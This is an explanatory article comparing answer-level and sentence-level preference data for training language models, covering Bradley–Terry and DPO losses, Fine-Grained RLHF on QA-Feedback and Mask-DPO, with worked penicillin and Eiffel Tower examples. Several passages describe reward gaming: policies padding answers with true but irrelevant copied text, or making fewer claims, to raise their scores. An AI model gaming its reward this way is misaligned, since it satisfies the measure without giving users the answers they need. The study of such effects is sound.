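# Sentence-level and answer-level preference data for training models on question answering and reasoning

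## What answer-level and sentence-level preference data record

Preference data record which of a language model's outputs people, or other models, judge to be better. Developers use them late in training, when a model already writes fluent text, to steer it towards correct and useful answers. Usually an annotator compares two whole answers to the same question and picks the better one. A judgement can also cover something smaller, such as one sentence, a marked stretch of text, or one step in the solution of a mathematical problem.

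A long answer usually has both correct and incorrect parts, so judgements of its individual sentences seem more useful for training than a single judgement of the whole answer. Only experiments can show how much they improve the trained model, and the experiments are easy to misread without knowing what each kind of data records and how training uses it.

### One question, two answers

Suppose a model receives the question "How was penicillin discovered?" and writes two answers of five sentences each.

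| | Answer A | | Answer B | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928. | true | The Scottish doctor Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin. | true |
| 2 | He was working at St Mary's Hospital in London. | true | He made the discovery in 1941. | false |
| 3 | A mould had contaminated a culture plate and killed the bacteria around it. | true | Bacteria near a mould on one of his plates had died. | true |
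| 4 | Fleming purified the drug himself within a year. | false | The mould belonged to the genus Penicillium, which gave the drug its name. | true |
| 5 | He shared the 1945 Nobel Prize in medicine with Howard Florey and Ernst Chain. | true | Fleming was working in Paris at the time. | false |

Most readers who know the history would prefer A. Four kinds of data would keep different things from that judgement.

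| Kind of data | What the record holds |
|---|---|
| Answer-level pair | The question, both answers, and "A is better" |
| Sentence-level labels | A: true, true, true, false, true. B: true, false, true, true, false |
| Span label | Answer A, error type "false", from word 30 to word 36 ("purified the drug himself within a year") |
| Pair of alternative sentences | The question and A's first three sentences; preferred next sentence: "A team at Oxford purified the drug more than a decade later."; rejected next sentence: "Fleming purified the drug himself within a year." |

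The answer-level pair doesn't record that one sentence in A is false or that three in B are true. An annotator who preferred A only for its tidier prose would have produced the same record. Sentence-level labels don't require a second answer, but they don't determine which answer is better overall, because a reader may mind a wrong year more than a wrong city. With a span label, the annotator also chooses where the error begins and ends, and another annotator might have marked only "himself within a year". In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) stored each marked error in their QA-Feedback dataset as an error type with a start and an end. The pair of alternative sentences is also a comparison, but its two texts are identical up to the point where one of them goes wrong. In mathematical reasoning, where the unit is a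 step, such a record is a step pair.

### From a comparison to a loss

Training on answer-level pairs usually involves three models. The policy is the language model that developers want to improve. The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before preference training, and it limits how far the policy drifts. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score.

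Annotators supply choices, while the reward model has to produce scores. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects the two. It assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average, over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, of

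$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

If the reward model gives Answer A a score of 1.2 and Answer B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.8. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is then σ(0.8), about 0.69. The annotator preferred A, so the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the annotator had chosen B, the loss would have been 1.17, and training would have adjusted the scores more strongly, in the opposite direction.

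The assumption that scores can represent preferences is an approximation. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, examined 15,001 decisive votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models, and found more circular preferences (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) than sampling noise would explain. No set of scores can reproduce circular preferences, but the misfit was small, at roughly 0.001 bits per vote, and pooling different voters and prompts can also produce them.

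With a reward model in hand, developers can use reinforcement learning to raise the scores of the policy's answers, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The policy $\pi$ that best solves this penalised problem has a known form, and solving that form for the score gives

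$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry loss yields the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

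$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big)\big], \qquad \rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained. The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio of answer $y$'s probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model.

If β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of Answer A from −60 to −58 and lowered that of Answer B from −55 to −58, the two log-ratios are +2 and −3. Their difference is 5, so the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.47. At the start of training, the policy and reference model are the same, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69.

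### Two typical answer-level datasets

For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 instructions and drew four models at random from a pool of 17 to answer each one. OpenAI's GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The scored answers form about 340,000 pairs. Cui and colleagues call the scores fine-grained, which is accurate in that each aspect has its own score. A false sentence should lower an answer's truthfulness score, but the score doesn't show which sentence was false.

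In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five human annotators compare each pair of answers on a six-point scale, from the first answer being much better to the second being much better, with no option for a tie. Agreement on the raw choices was moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team then discarded outlying votes and pairs on which the annotators split. Agreement on the remaining 7,118 pairs was 0.88, partly because of the discarding itself.

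The annotators also wrote justifications, which could in principle point to the faulty sentence, but the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't use them. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write the justification before its verdict. It scored 88.1 on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, while a model trained to give only the verdict scored 90.0. Using the strength of the preference worked better. Multiplying each pair's Bradley–Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3, according to how much better the annotators found the preferred answer, raised the score from 91.5 to 92.7.

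### Every sentence moves the same way

A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for the parts, each given what came before. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, use this to write the DPO log-ratio sentence by sentence, for an answer made of sentences $s_1$ to $s_N$:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i \mid x, s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})}$$

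Only the sum of the sentences' log-ratios enters the loss. Answer A's log-ratio of +2 could come from equal rises in all five sentences or entirely from the false sentence about purification, and the loss would be 0.47 either way. The gradient, which is the direction and size of the training update, doesn't distinguish between the sentences either. It multiplies the log-probability of every sentence in A by the same factor, β σ(−0.5), about 0.038 in the example, and every sentence in B by minus that factor. So DPO pushes up the false claim that Fleming purified the drug as hard as the true date, and pushes down B's true sentence about the drug's name as hard as the one about Paris.

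Credit assignment is the problem of determining which parts of an answer caused it to be judged good or bad. With an answer-level label, this has to happen entirely during training. A pair of alternative sentences that follow the same text solves most of the problem in advance, because the shared text contributes identical terms to both log-ratios. These terms cancel, so the training signal applies only to the sentences that differ.

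Answer-level labels can still teach a model something about individual sentences. Over many thousands of pairs, false claims should appear more often in rejected answers than in preferred ones, and the training updates to sentences that did not affect the preference partly cancel out. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, looked for this effect in a model they had trained with DPO on preferences between whole summaries. They took a correct summary of a post about a job interview, changed the offered salary from 38 thousand to 250 thousand and the entry-level job to a management one, and computed the log-ratio of each token (a word or a piece of one). The values changed at the two planted errors and stayed about the same elsewhere. This is credit assignment from answer-level feedback, but the evidence is a handful of examples judged by eye.

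Recent work suggests that weighting every token in an answer equally still limits performance. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) keeps the answer-level labels and changes only how strongly DPO penalises each token of the rejected answer. A token gets a weaker penalty if lowering its probability would also tend to undo what the model learns from preferred answers. This improved on ordinary DPO by 0.97 points, averaged over 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. However, all the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73, so the method also weakens the penalty overall. *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) reweights tokens during training using signals from the model itself, and reports gains over DPO of up to 9.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.2 on Arena-Hard, two tests of general chat quality. Neither method collected new labels, so when sentence-level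 data outperforms plain DPO, better token weighting might have produced the same gain without that data.

Because the DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, it can improve even as the preferred answer becomes less likely. If the log-probability of A falls from −60 to −61 and that of B falls from −55 to −61, the log-ratios are −1 and −6. The difference is again 5, so the loss is the same as before. *TAB-PO* (2026) points out that DPO sets no minimum probability for any token in the preferred answer, including the few tokens that make the answer correct. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that some decline is expected when developers first fine-tune the model on the preferred answers and then use the result as the reference model, which is common practice.

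### Where a reward lands

The same problem takes another form in reinforcement learning. The policy generates an answer token by token, and training makes tokens more likely when the reward that follows them is higher than expected. Wu and colleagues explain that with an ordinary reward model, the last token receives the whole score and every earlier token receives zero, apart from a small penalty for departing from the reference model. With sentence-level rewards, the policy receives a reward at the end of each sentence.

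Suppose a true sentence gets a reward of +1 and a false one −1. The five sentences of answer A then get +1, +1, +1, −1 and +1, or the whole answer gets a single reward of 3 at the end. The total is the same either way, but the reward still to come differs. With the single reward, it is 3 from every position in the answer. With sentence rewards, it is 0 at the start of the false sentence and +1 just after it, so the rewards show which sentence caused the loss.

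Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm, can recover some of this through its value model, which estimates at each token how much reward lies ahead. If the estimate drops while the policy is writing the false sentence, PPO makes that sentence less likely. When the only reward comes at the end of the answer, the value model has to learn from many finished answers that such sentences predict low scores. Rewards at the end of each sentence provide much of that information directly if the sentence scores are accurate.

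### How much a label can convey

A label with $k$ possible values carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits of information. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two outcomes are equally likely.

| Label | Most it can carry | Five sentences | Eight steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison, no ties | 1 bit | 1 | 1 |
| Position of the first error, if any | log₂(n + 1) bits | 2.6 | 3.2 |
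| A yes/no label on each unit | n bits | 5 | 8 |

A comparison of two answers records at most one bit of information, however long the answers are. A six-point scale like that of HelpSteer2-Preference raises the maximum to 2.6 bits, but the additional information is about how much better one answer is, not where the errors are. Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) notes that if a model samples k answers to a prompt and each is rewarded as right or wrong, the useful information is at most k bits, regardless of the answers' length.

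Step labels matter for reasoning because one mistake often spoils everything after it. An outcome reward model learns from labels on whether a solution's final answer is right, while a process reward model learns from labels on the separate steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built the step-label dataset PRM800K for *Let's Verify Step by Step* and deliberately used the labels only up to the first wrong step. As a result, both kinds of supervision show that every step is right when a solution is fully correct. When a solution is wrong, both show that it contains a mistake, and the step labels also show where the first one is.

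Real labels carry less information than these maximums. If nine sentences in ten are true, a true/false label carries about 0.47 bits on average, and five labels carry at most 2.3. Errors also tend to cluster, which lowers the total further. Even a label with maximum entropy can contain no information about quality. For example, an annotator who knows nothing about penicillin and has no time to check might choose between A and B by tossing a coin. Each choice would be unpredictable and so have one bit of entropy, but Bradley–Terry training on these choices would fit equal scores to the two answers.

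Xing models the annotator's attention as a factor that multiplies the true difference in quality. When attention is low, the information in a label is proportional to the square of that factor, so halving attention roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. This effect may matter more than the ceilings. If a question about one sentence makes an annotator check a fact they would have missed when glancing at two long answers, the sentence-level label is better informed as well as more specific.

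### The unit labelled and the unit trained on

Sentence-level labels are often used to train on whole answers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, sampled ten short biographies of each person from a model. GPT-3.5 split them into single claims, and a smaller model checked each claim against Wikipedia. Each biography's score was its share of supported claims, and in every pair of biographies of the same person, the one with the higher score became the preferred answer for DPO. The labels were therefore on claims, which are smaller than most sentences, but the training was on whole biographies. In the penicillin example, this procedure would find four true sentences out of five in A and three in B, but record only that A is better. DPO would then raise the probability of A's false sentence about purification along with its true ones. A 7-billion-parameter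 model trained with this method still made 58% fewer factual errors per claim in biographies than Llama-2-chat, a model of the same size that Meta had trained on human preferences. This result is evidence for checking claims carefully, but provides little evidence about training on sentences.

Answer-level preferences can also be used to train a reward model that scores individual sentences. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) does this with UltraFeedback's answer-level pairs, in which no annotator judged individual sentences. The model scores each sentence, and a weighted sum of these scores gives the answer's score. Only that sum enters the Bradley–Terry loss. Reinforcement learning then places a reward at the end of each sentence.

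## Marked errors against ranked answers in long-form question answering

When Wu and colleagues built QA-Feedback, they had the same people judge answers to the same questions twice, once by marking errors and once by comparing whole answers. This lets the two kinds of data be compared directly. They tested training on the marked errors, a method they named Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), against training on the whole-answer comparisons.

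### The questions and the workers

The questions come from ASQA, an earlier dataset of factual questions with more than one reasonable reading. One example is "Who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920?" Arthur Meighen succeeded Robert Borden in July of that year, so a good answer covers both men. Human-written answers are about 65 words long. Wu and colleagues supplied relevant Wikipedia passages with each question, which turned the task into reading comprehension and gave annotators a fixed text for checking facts. A statement that the passages don't support counts as an error even if it is true, unless it is common knowledge.

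The dataset has 3,853 questions for training, 500 for development and 948 for testing. The team fine-tuned T5-large, a Google model with about 770 million parameters, on human-written answers to 1,000 of the training questions. This model was the starting policy. It also generated answers to the other 2,853 training questions and the 500 development questions for people to judge. The team picked 15 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers as judges after reviewing about 70 submissions to a qualifying test.

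In the marking task, a worker read one answer, highlighted every error and chose its type. The worker also identified passage sentences with information missing from the answer, then corrected the answer with as few edits as possible. In the comparison task, a worker read four answers to one question and judged all six pairs, with ties allowed. The worker had to consider all the errors they could find but did not record them.

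### Three types of error and three units

| Type of error | Unit | Agreement between two workers |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Sub-sentence | 83% |
| Wrong or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

Wu and colleagues had two workers separately mark errors in each of 300 answers. The workers seldom highlighted exactly the same words, but they mostly agreed on whether a given sub-sentence (a piece of a sentence between commas or semicolons) contained something irrelevant and whether a given sentence contained a factual error. For training, the team therefore converted the highlighted spans to labels on whole sub-sentences and sentences.

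The percentages do not correct for chance agreement. Workers judged 75% of answers incomplete, and two people labeling at random in that proportion would agree on about 62% of answers, so the 85% agreement on completeness is weaker than it looks. Relevance errors affected roughly half the sub-sentences, so chance agreement is near 50% and the 83% agreement on relevance is a stronger result.

Wu and colleagues also observed that workers agreed more on marked errors than on comparisons, but gave no agreement figure for the comparisons. In *FoRAG*, Cai, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured agreement on the factuality of Chinese answers based on web pages. Two rounds of human judgements agreed on 69.5% of whole answers and 93.1% of sentences. Chance agreement could also explain most of that difference. If 93% of sentences are correct, which is typical of the models in their experiments, two sets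 of labels assigned at random in that proportion would agree on about 87% of sentences.

Workers checked a piece of text for factual errors only if they had not already marked it as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. Those three problems account for 76% of the marked spans and factual errors for 24%, but some of the irrelevant text was probably false as well.

### Three reward models and one formula

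Each type of error has its own reward model, built on Longformer, a small language model that can process long inputs. The relevance model classifies every sub-sentence and gives +1 for "no error" and −1 for "error". Its training data contained 7,379 sub-sentences with an error and 8,059 without. The factuality model does the same for sentences, with the passages included in its input. Its training data contained 1,600 sentences with an error and 3,411 without, and excluded sentences that workers had marked only as irrelevant, since nobody had checked their facts.

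Completeness still had to be judged by comparing whole answers, because missing information has no position in the text. The workers had not compared answers for completeness, so the team derived the comparisons from the workers' corrected answers. A program matched each part of a corrected answer to the passage sentence it most resembled, and did the same for four answers sampled from the policy. An answer counted as more complete if it covered more of the passage sentences matched to the corrected answer. The team trained a reward model on the resulting 6,821 pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

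During reinforcement learning, the token at position $t$ receives the reward

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $k$ runs over the three reward models, $L_k$ is the number of units into which model $k$ divides the answer, and $T_j^k$ is the position of the last token of unit $j$. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, so a unit's score $R_k$ applies only at its last token. The weights $w_k$ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, with β = 0.3.

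Suppose the policy answers the penicillin question with "Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, a year before the Wall Street Crash. He purified the drug himself within a year." The remark about the crash is irrelevant and the second sentence is false. If the completeness model scores the whole answer at 0.2, the rewards before the penalty are:

| Last token of | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Sum |
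|---|---|---|---|---|
| "… penicillin in 1928," | +0.3 | | | +0.30 |
| "… the Wall Street Crash." | −0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.20 |
| "… within a year." | +0.3 | −0.5 | +0.06 | −0.14 |

The penalty applies at every token. If training has doubled the probability of a token, its reward falls by 0.3 × log 2, or about 0.21.

Under this formula, a true but irrelevant sentence without a comma receives 0.5 for its facts and loses 0.3 for its irrelevance, a net gain of 0.2. As a side effect, the policy can increase its reward by padding an answer with true statements, and the safest source of these is the passages.

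### What the same money bought

Marking errors and ranking answers each took a worker about six minutes per question and paid $1.65 on average, or $16.50 an hour. Wu and colleagues conclude that marking errors costs no more than collecting preferences. That holds for the budget as a whole, but marking cost four times as much per answer read, because $1.65 bought either one marked and corrected answer or six comparisons among four answers.

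The comparison task yielded 14,981 pairs after the team dropped ties. The marking task yielded about 15,400 labelled sub-sentences, 5,000 labelled sentences and the corrected answers used to make the completeness pairs. The six comparisons for each question are partly redundant, since a worker who prefers A to B and B to C will nearly always prefer A to C. But marking covers only a quarter as many answers, so the reward models trained on it learn from less varied text.

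### Results

The team used PPO to train the same starting policy with either the three reward models or a single one trained on the overall preferences. They also fine-tuned a T5-large model on human-written answers to all 3,853 training questions. Each answer takes about 15 minutes to write.

| Training | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.513 | 0.749 | −0.053 | 48.96 |
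| Human-written answers to all questions | 0.508 | 0.756 | 0.044 | 49.63 |
| Overall preferences | 0.482 | 0.781 | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| Marked errors | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 49.93 |

The relevance and facts columns give the share of sub-sentences and sentences, respectively, in which the reward models detected no error. Completeness is the third reward model's average score. ROUGE measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a human-written answer.

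The scores favour marked errors, but the first three columns come from the reward models used to train the fine-grained policy. A policy can raise such a score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. The preference-trained policy could not do this because it was not trained on those rewards. ROUGE is the only independent measure in the table, and the two policies' ROUGE scores differ by 0.09 points.

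Human judgements are therefore better evidence. The same group of workers examined answers to 200 test questions and found fewer factual errors and fewer irrelevant or repetitive passages from the policy trained on marked errors. The preference-trained policy produced more irrelevant or repetitive passages than the starting policy. On completeness, the policy trained on marked errors won 19.5% of comparisons against the preference-trained one, lost 9.5% and tied 71%. A split that uneven would arise by chance about one time in eighty.

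The two policies were much closer on overall quality. Workers preferred the answer from the policy trained on marked errors for 30.5% of questions (61) and the answer from the preference-trained policy for 24.5% (49), with 45% ties. Two equally good systems would produce a gap at least that large nearly three times in ten. Still, the preference-trained policy did not win, even though its reward model had learned to predict overall preference.

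The answers to the question about Canada illustrate what the workers' marks cover. The starting policy wrongly wrote that Meighen was prime minister from 1920 to 1926, though he was out of office for most of that time. The preference-trained policy gave the correct dates but added a sentence on when Meighen had led the Conservative Party, which Wu and colleagues marked as an error even though it was true. The policy trained on marked errors gave the same dates without the extra sentence. The two policies' answers were otherwise almost identical, and both were copied nearly word for word from the passages.

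### What the reward models' accuracies mean

On development data, the factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, and the relevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly. The completeness model picked the right answer in 70.9% of pairs, but the overall preference model did so in only 57.2%. Wu and colleagues take this as support for their view that judging a long answer as a whole is more ambiguous than judging it for one kind of error.

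The four figures come from different tasks. If the development data resemble the training data, calling every sentence correct would score about 68%, so the factuality model is roughly ten points better than a constant guess. The same guess would score about 52% on relevance, so the relevance model improves more on its baseline even though its score is lower. Only the two pairwise models share a baseline, at 50%. But the completeness labels came from a program that measured overlap with the passages, and such a rule may be easier to learn than people's overall preferences.

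In a sample of 20 mistakes, the factuality model often misjudged sentences that rephrased the passages instead of copying them. This further rewards the policy for copying. The relevance model's mistakes concerned background information, and people can reasonably disagree about how much of that an answer needs.

A more accurate reward model does not guarantee better training either. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small, base and large T5 models on QA-Feedback with many versions of each reward model. The versions' accuracy on facts ranged from 64% to 77%, and those of moderate accuracy produced the best policies. However, the study graded the policies with other reward models for the same three types of error, without human judges, so this finding has the same weakness as the automatic scores above.

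### Changing or removing a reward

The weights in the formula strongly affect the answers. Raising the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 shortened answers from an average length of 99 to 75 and lowered the factuality score from 0.816 to 0.760. Lowering the weight from 0.3 to 0.2 lengthened answers to 110 and raised factuality to 0.860, but reduced relevance from 0.513 to 0.425. This is consistent with padding, because a lower relevance weight increases the reward for each true but irrelevant sentence.

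The preference-trained policy's factuality score of 0.781 falls within this range. At a relevance weight of 0.4, the policy trained on marked errors would have scored lower than the preference-trained policy on factuality and higher on relevance. Its published advantage on both depends partly on a search over the weights, and a single preference reward has no such weights to search. But the adjustable weights also let a developer make answers shorter or fuller without new labels.

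Wu and colleagues also removed each reward model in turn and measured the result on the development questions:

| Reward models used | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179 |
| Without facts | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 94 |

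The policy trained without the relevance model copied long stretches of the passages. When asked how much it cost to raise the cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, it described the salvage operation at length and gave the total cost of the disaster twice. The policy trained without the factuality model answered in one sentence that raising the ship had cost about $2 billion, but the passage gives that figure for the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping. This policy's factuality score was 0.640, well below the starting policy's 0.735 on the same questions. Marking only one or two kinds of error can thus make a model worse than before on the unmarked kinds.

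### Separating the unit from the type of error

The main experiment changed several things at once. One policy learned from a single overall score at the end of the answer, and the other learned from separate scores for three types of error, two of which were scored within the answer. Separating the types of error could explain the improvement even if scoring smaller parts of the answer had no effect. A third policy, trained on separate whole-answer scores for relevance, facts and completeness, would have distinguished between these explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

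The same paper has a smaller experiment that does isolate the placement of the reward. GPT-2 large was trained to continue web text that tends to provoke offensive output, with rewards from Perspective, an automatic toxicity detector. One policy received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity of the text before that sentence was added minus its toxicity afterward. These differences add up to the whole-text reward apart from a constant, so the two conditions differed only in when the reward arrived.

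The test metric was the worst toxicity among four samples, averaged over prompts. It fell from 0.192 for GPT-2 without either reward to 0.130 with the whole-text reward and 0.081 with the sentence rewards. Sentence rewards also gave better fluency and reduced toxicity in fewer training steps. This is good evidence that the placement of rewards can matter by itself. But the texts had at most 48 tokens, enough for only a few sentences, and the same detector was used for both the rewards and the test metric.

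Later studies made similar comparisons for factual answers, using larger models. Cai and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to answer questions from retrieved web pages and rewarded only factuality, so the type of error stayed fixed. An automatic judge assessed whole answers, sentences, or the individual claims within a sentence. They averaged or otherwise combined the claim scores for each sentence, so even the policy trained on claim labels received its rewards at the ends of sentences.

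Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, also kept the labelled unit fixed. They had the policy itself check each claim in its answer against Wikipedia, then assigned the resulting rewards to the end of the claim, the end of the sentence or, combined into one value, the end of the answer.

| Experiment | Before | Reward per answer | Reward or labels per sentence | Reward or labels per claim |
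|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, Chinese | 0.658 | 0.756 | 0.807 | 0.822 |
| Cai and colleagues, English | 0.798 | 0.849 | 0.879 | 0.890 |
| Wen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.638 | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.668 |
| Wen and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.639 | 0.647 | 0.669 | 0.686 |

The first two rows give the share of answers that GPT-4 judged factually consistent with their sources, and the last two give the average share of correct claims on three sets of questions. Smaller units scored higher in every row. In Cai and colleagues' experiments, though, one factuality reward per answer already produced about two thirds of the gain from sentence-level training. Moving from answer-level to sentence-level training corrected another 20 of 398 answers in Chinese and 8 of 272 in English. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same change added only 0.004.

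Smaller units did not always improve results. When Cai and colleagues kept the sentence labels but trained the reward model to learn a separate value for each token, the Chinese score fell from 0.807 to 0.781. They suspect overfitting caused the drop. Their best method, which used claim labels, took about 68% longer to train than the whole-answer version, while Wu and colleagues measured an overhead of about 1% for their three small reward models.

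The measure used by Wen and colleagues also favours caution, because a model can raise its share of correct claims by making fewer claims. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 73% of requests for a biography. It answered 65% after training with a reward per answer, 64% with a reward per sentence and 59% with a reward per claim. Training also lowered the average number of both correct and wrong facts.

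A 2026 study of financial questions, *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification*, likewise found that training Qwen3-8B with a fine-grained reward led to higher faithfulness and steadier training than a whole-answer reward. The whole-answer reward was 1 for an answer with no factual errors and 0 otherwise, so an answer with one error scored the same as an answer with many. This makes it a weaker baseline than a graded score for the whole answer.

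### Later use of QA-Feedback

Wu and colleagues released the dataset in June 2023 and their code a month later, and other researchers have mostly used both to study how to balance competing goals. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) used the preference pairs and the three reward models to test a multi-objective version of DPO. *Bone Soups* (2025) and *Merge and Guide* (2025) used the reward models to test ways of merging or steering models so that a user can choose the balance. These papers study the trade-off between relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, so they don't test whether marked errors are more useful than comparisons.

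Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024) came closest to a second test in *ALaRM*. They trained the same T5-large policy with either the released factuality model or UltraRM-13B, a much larger reward model that scores whole answers. GPT-3.5 preferred the answers from the factuality-trained policy in 55.9% of decided cases, while UltraRM, acting as judge, preferred those from the UltraRM-trained policy by the same margin. The factuality-trained policy's answers were a third longer, at 117 tokens against 88, and a language model acting as judge may simply favour longer answers.

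Lai and colleagues then combined the two rewards, adding the factuality reward only when an answer's UltraRM score was already high. GPT-3.5 preferred the resulting model's answers to those of the model trained on UltraRM alone in 59.1% of decided cases, and to those of the model trained on factuality alone in 49.2%. The combined model's answers averaged 98 tokens and matched the factuality score of the model trained on factuality alone.

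## Sentence-level factuality labels used to mask answer pairs

Gu and colleagues derived Mask-DPO from the sentence-by-sentence form of the DPO loss. A model labels each sentence in a pair of answers as true or false, and training ignores false sentences in the preferred answer and true sentences in the rejected one. Fine-Grained RLHF needed paid workers, three reward models and reinforcement learning, but Mask-DPO needs none of these. The same pairs can also be used for ordinary DPO, which makes it easy to isolate the effect of the mask.

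### From sampled answers to labelled pairs

The training set has 8,046 questions, three on each of 2,682 topics. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated 32 answers to each question. A labelling model, ANAH-v2, then labelled each sentence in these answers.

In *ANAH-v2*, Gu, Ji and colleagues (2024) built the labeller from a 7-billion-parameter model. The labeller first determines whether a sentence contains any checkable fact. If so, it extracts the relevant passages from a reference document and compares the sentence with them. The four possible labels are "no fact", "no hallucination", "contradictory" and "unverifiable". The first training data came from *ANAH* (2024), a set of about 12,000 sentence labels that people had checked. The model then labelled more answers, taking a majority vote over several attempts at each sentence, and the team retrained it on the results. After two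 such rounds, the dataset contained about 822,000 labelled sentences. Accuracy on held-out *ANAH* labels rose from 84.9% to 89.6%, compared with 87.0% for GPT-4. However, GPT-4 had drafted the *ANAH* labels and the human checkers tended to leave its drafts unchanged, so these figures partly measure agreement with GPT-4.

Mask-DPO reduces the four labels to two, counting "no fact" and "no hallucination" as true and the others as false. An answer's score is its share of true sentences, and the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 32 answers form the pair. Gu and colleagues discarded a pair if the two answers were the same, the preferred answer had no true sentences, or the rejected answer had no false sentences.

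Even the best of 32 answers usually contains errors. Picking the best of 32 answers from the untrained model gave a score of 76% on the test questions. If the training questions are about as hard, roughly a quarter of the sentences in the preferred answers are false, and plain DPO would make all of those false sentences more likely.

### The masked loss

Let $\rho(s_i)$ be the log-ratio of sentence $i$, given the question and the preceding sentences. Mask-DPO sums these only over the true sentences of the preferred answer $y_w$ and the false sentences of the rejected answer $y_l$:

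$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{i \in \text{true}(y_w)} \rho(s_i) \;-\; \beta \sum_{j \in \text{false}(y_l)} \rho(s_j)\Big)\Big]$$

Suppose the question is "What is the Eiffel Tower?" and training has already moved the log-ratios as follows:

| Preferred answer | Label | Log-ratio | Rejected answer | Label | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
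| The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris. | true | +0.5 | The Eiffel Tower is a landmark in Paris. | true | −1.0 |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built it. | true | +1.0 | It opened in 1925. | false | −1.5 |
| It opened in 1889. | true | +0.5 | It is the tallest structure in Europe. | false | −0.5 |
| Its frame is steel. | false | +1.0 | Its frame is wrought iron. | true | −1.0 |

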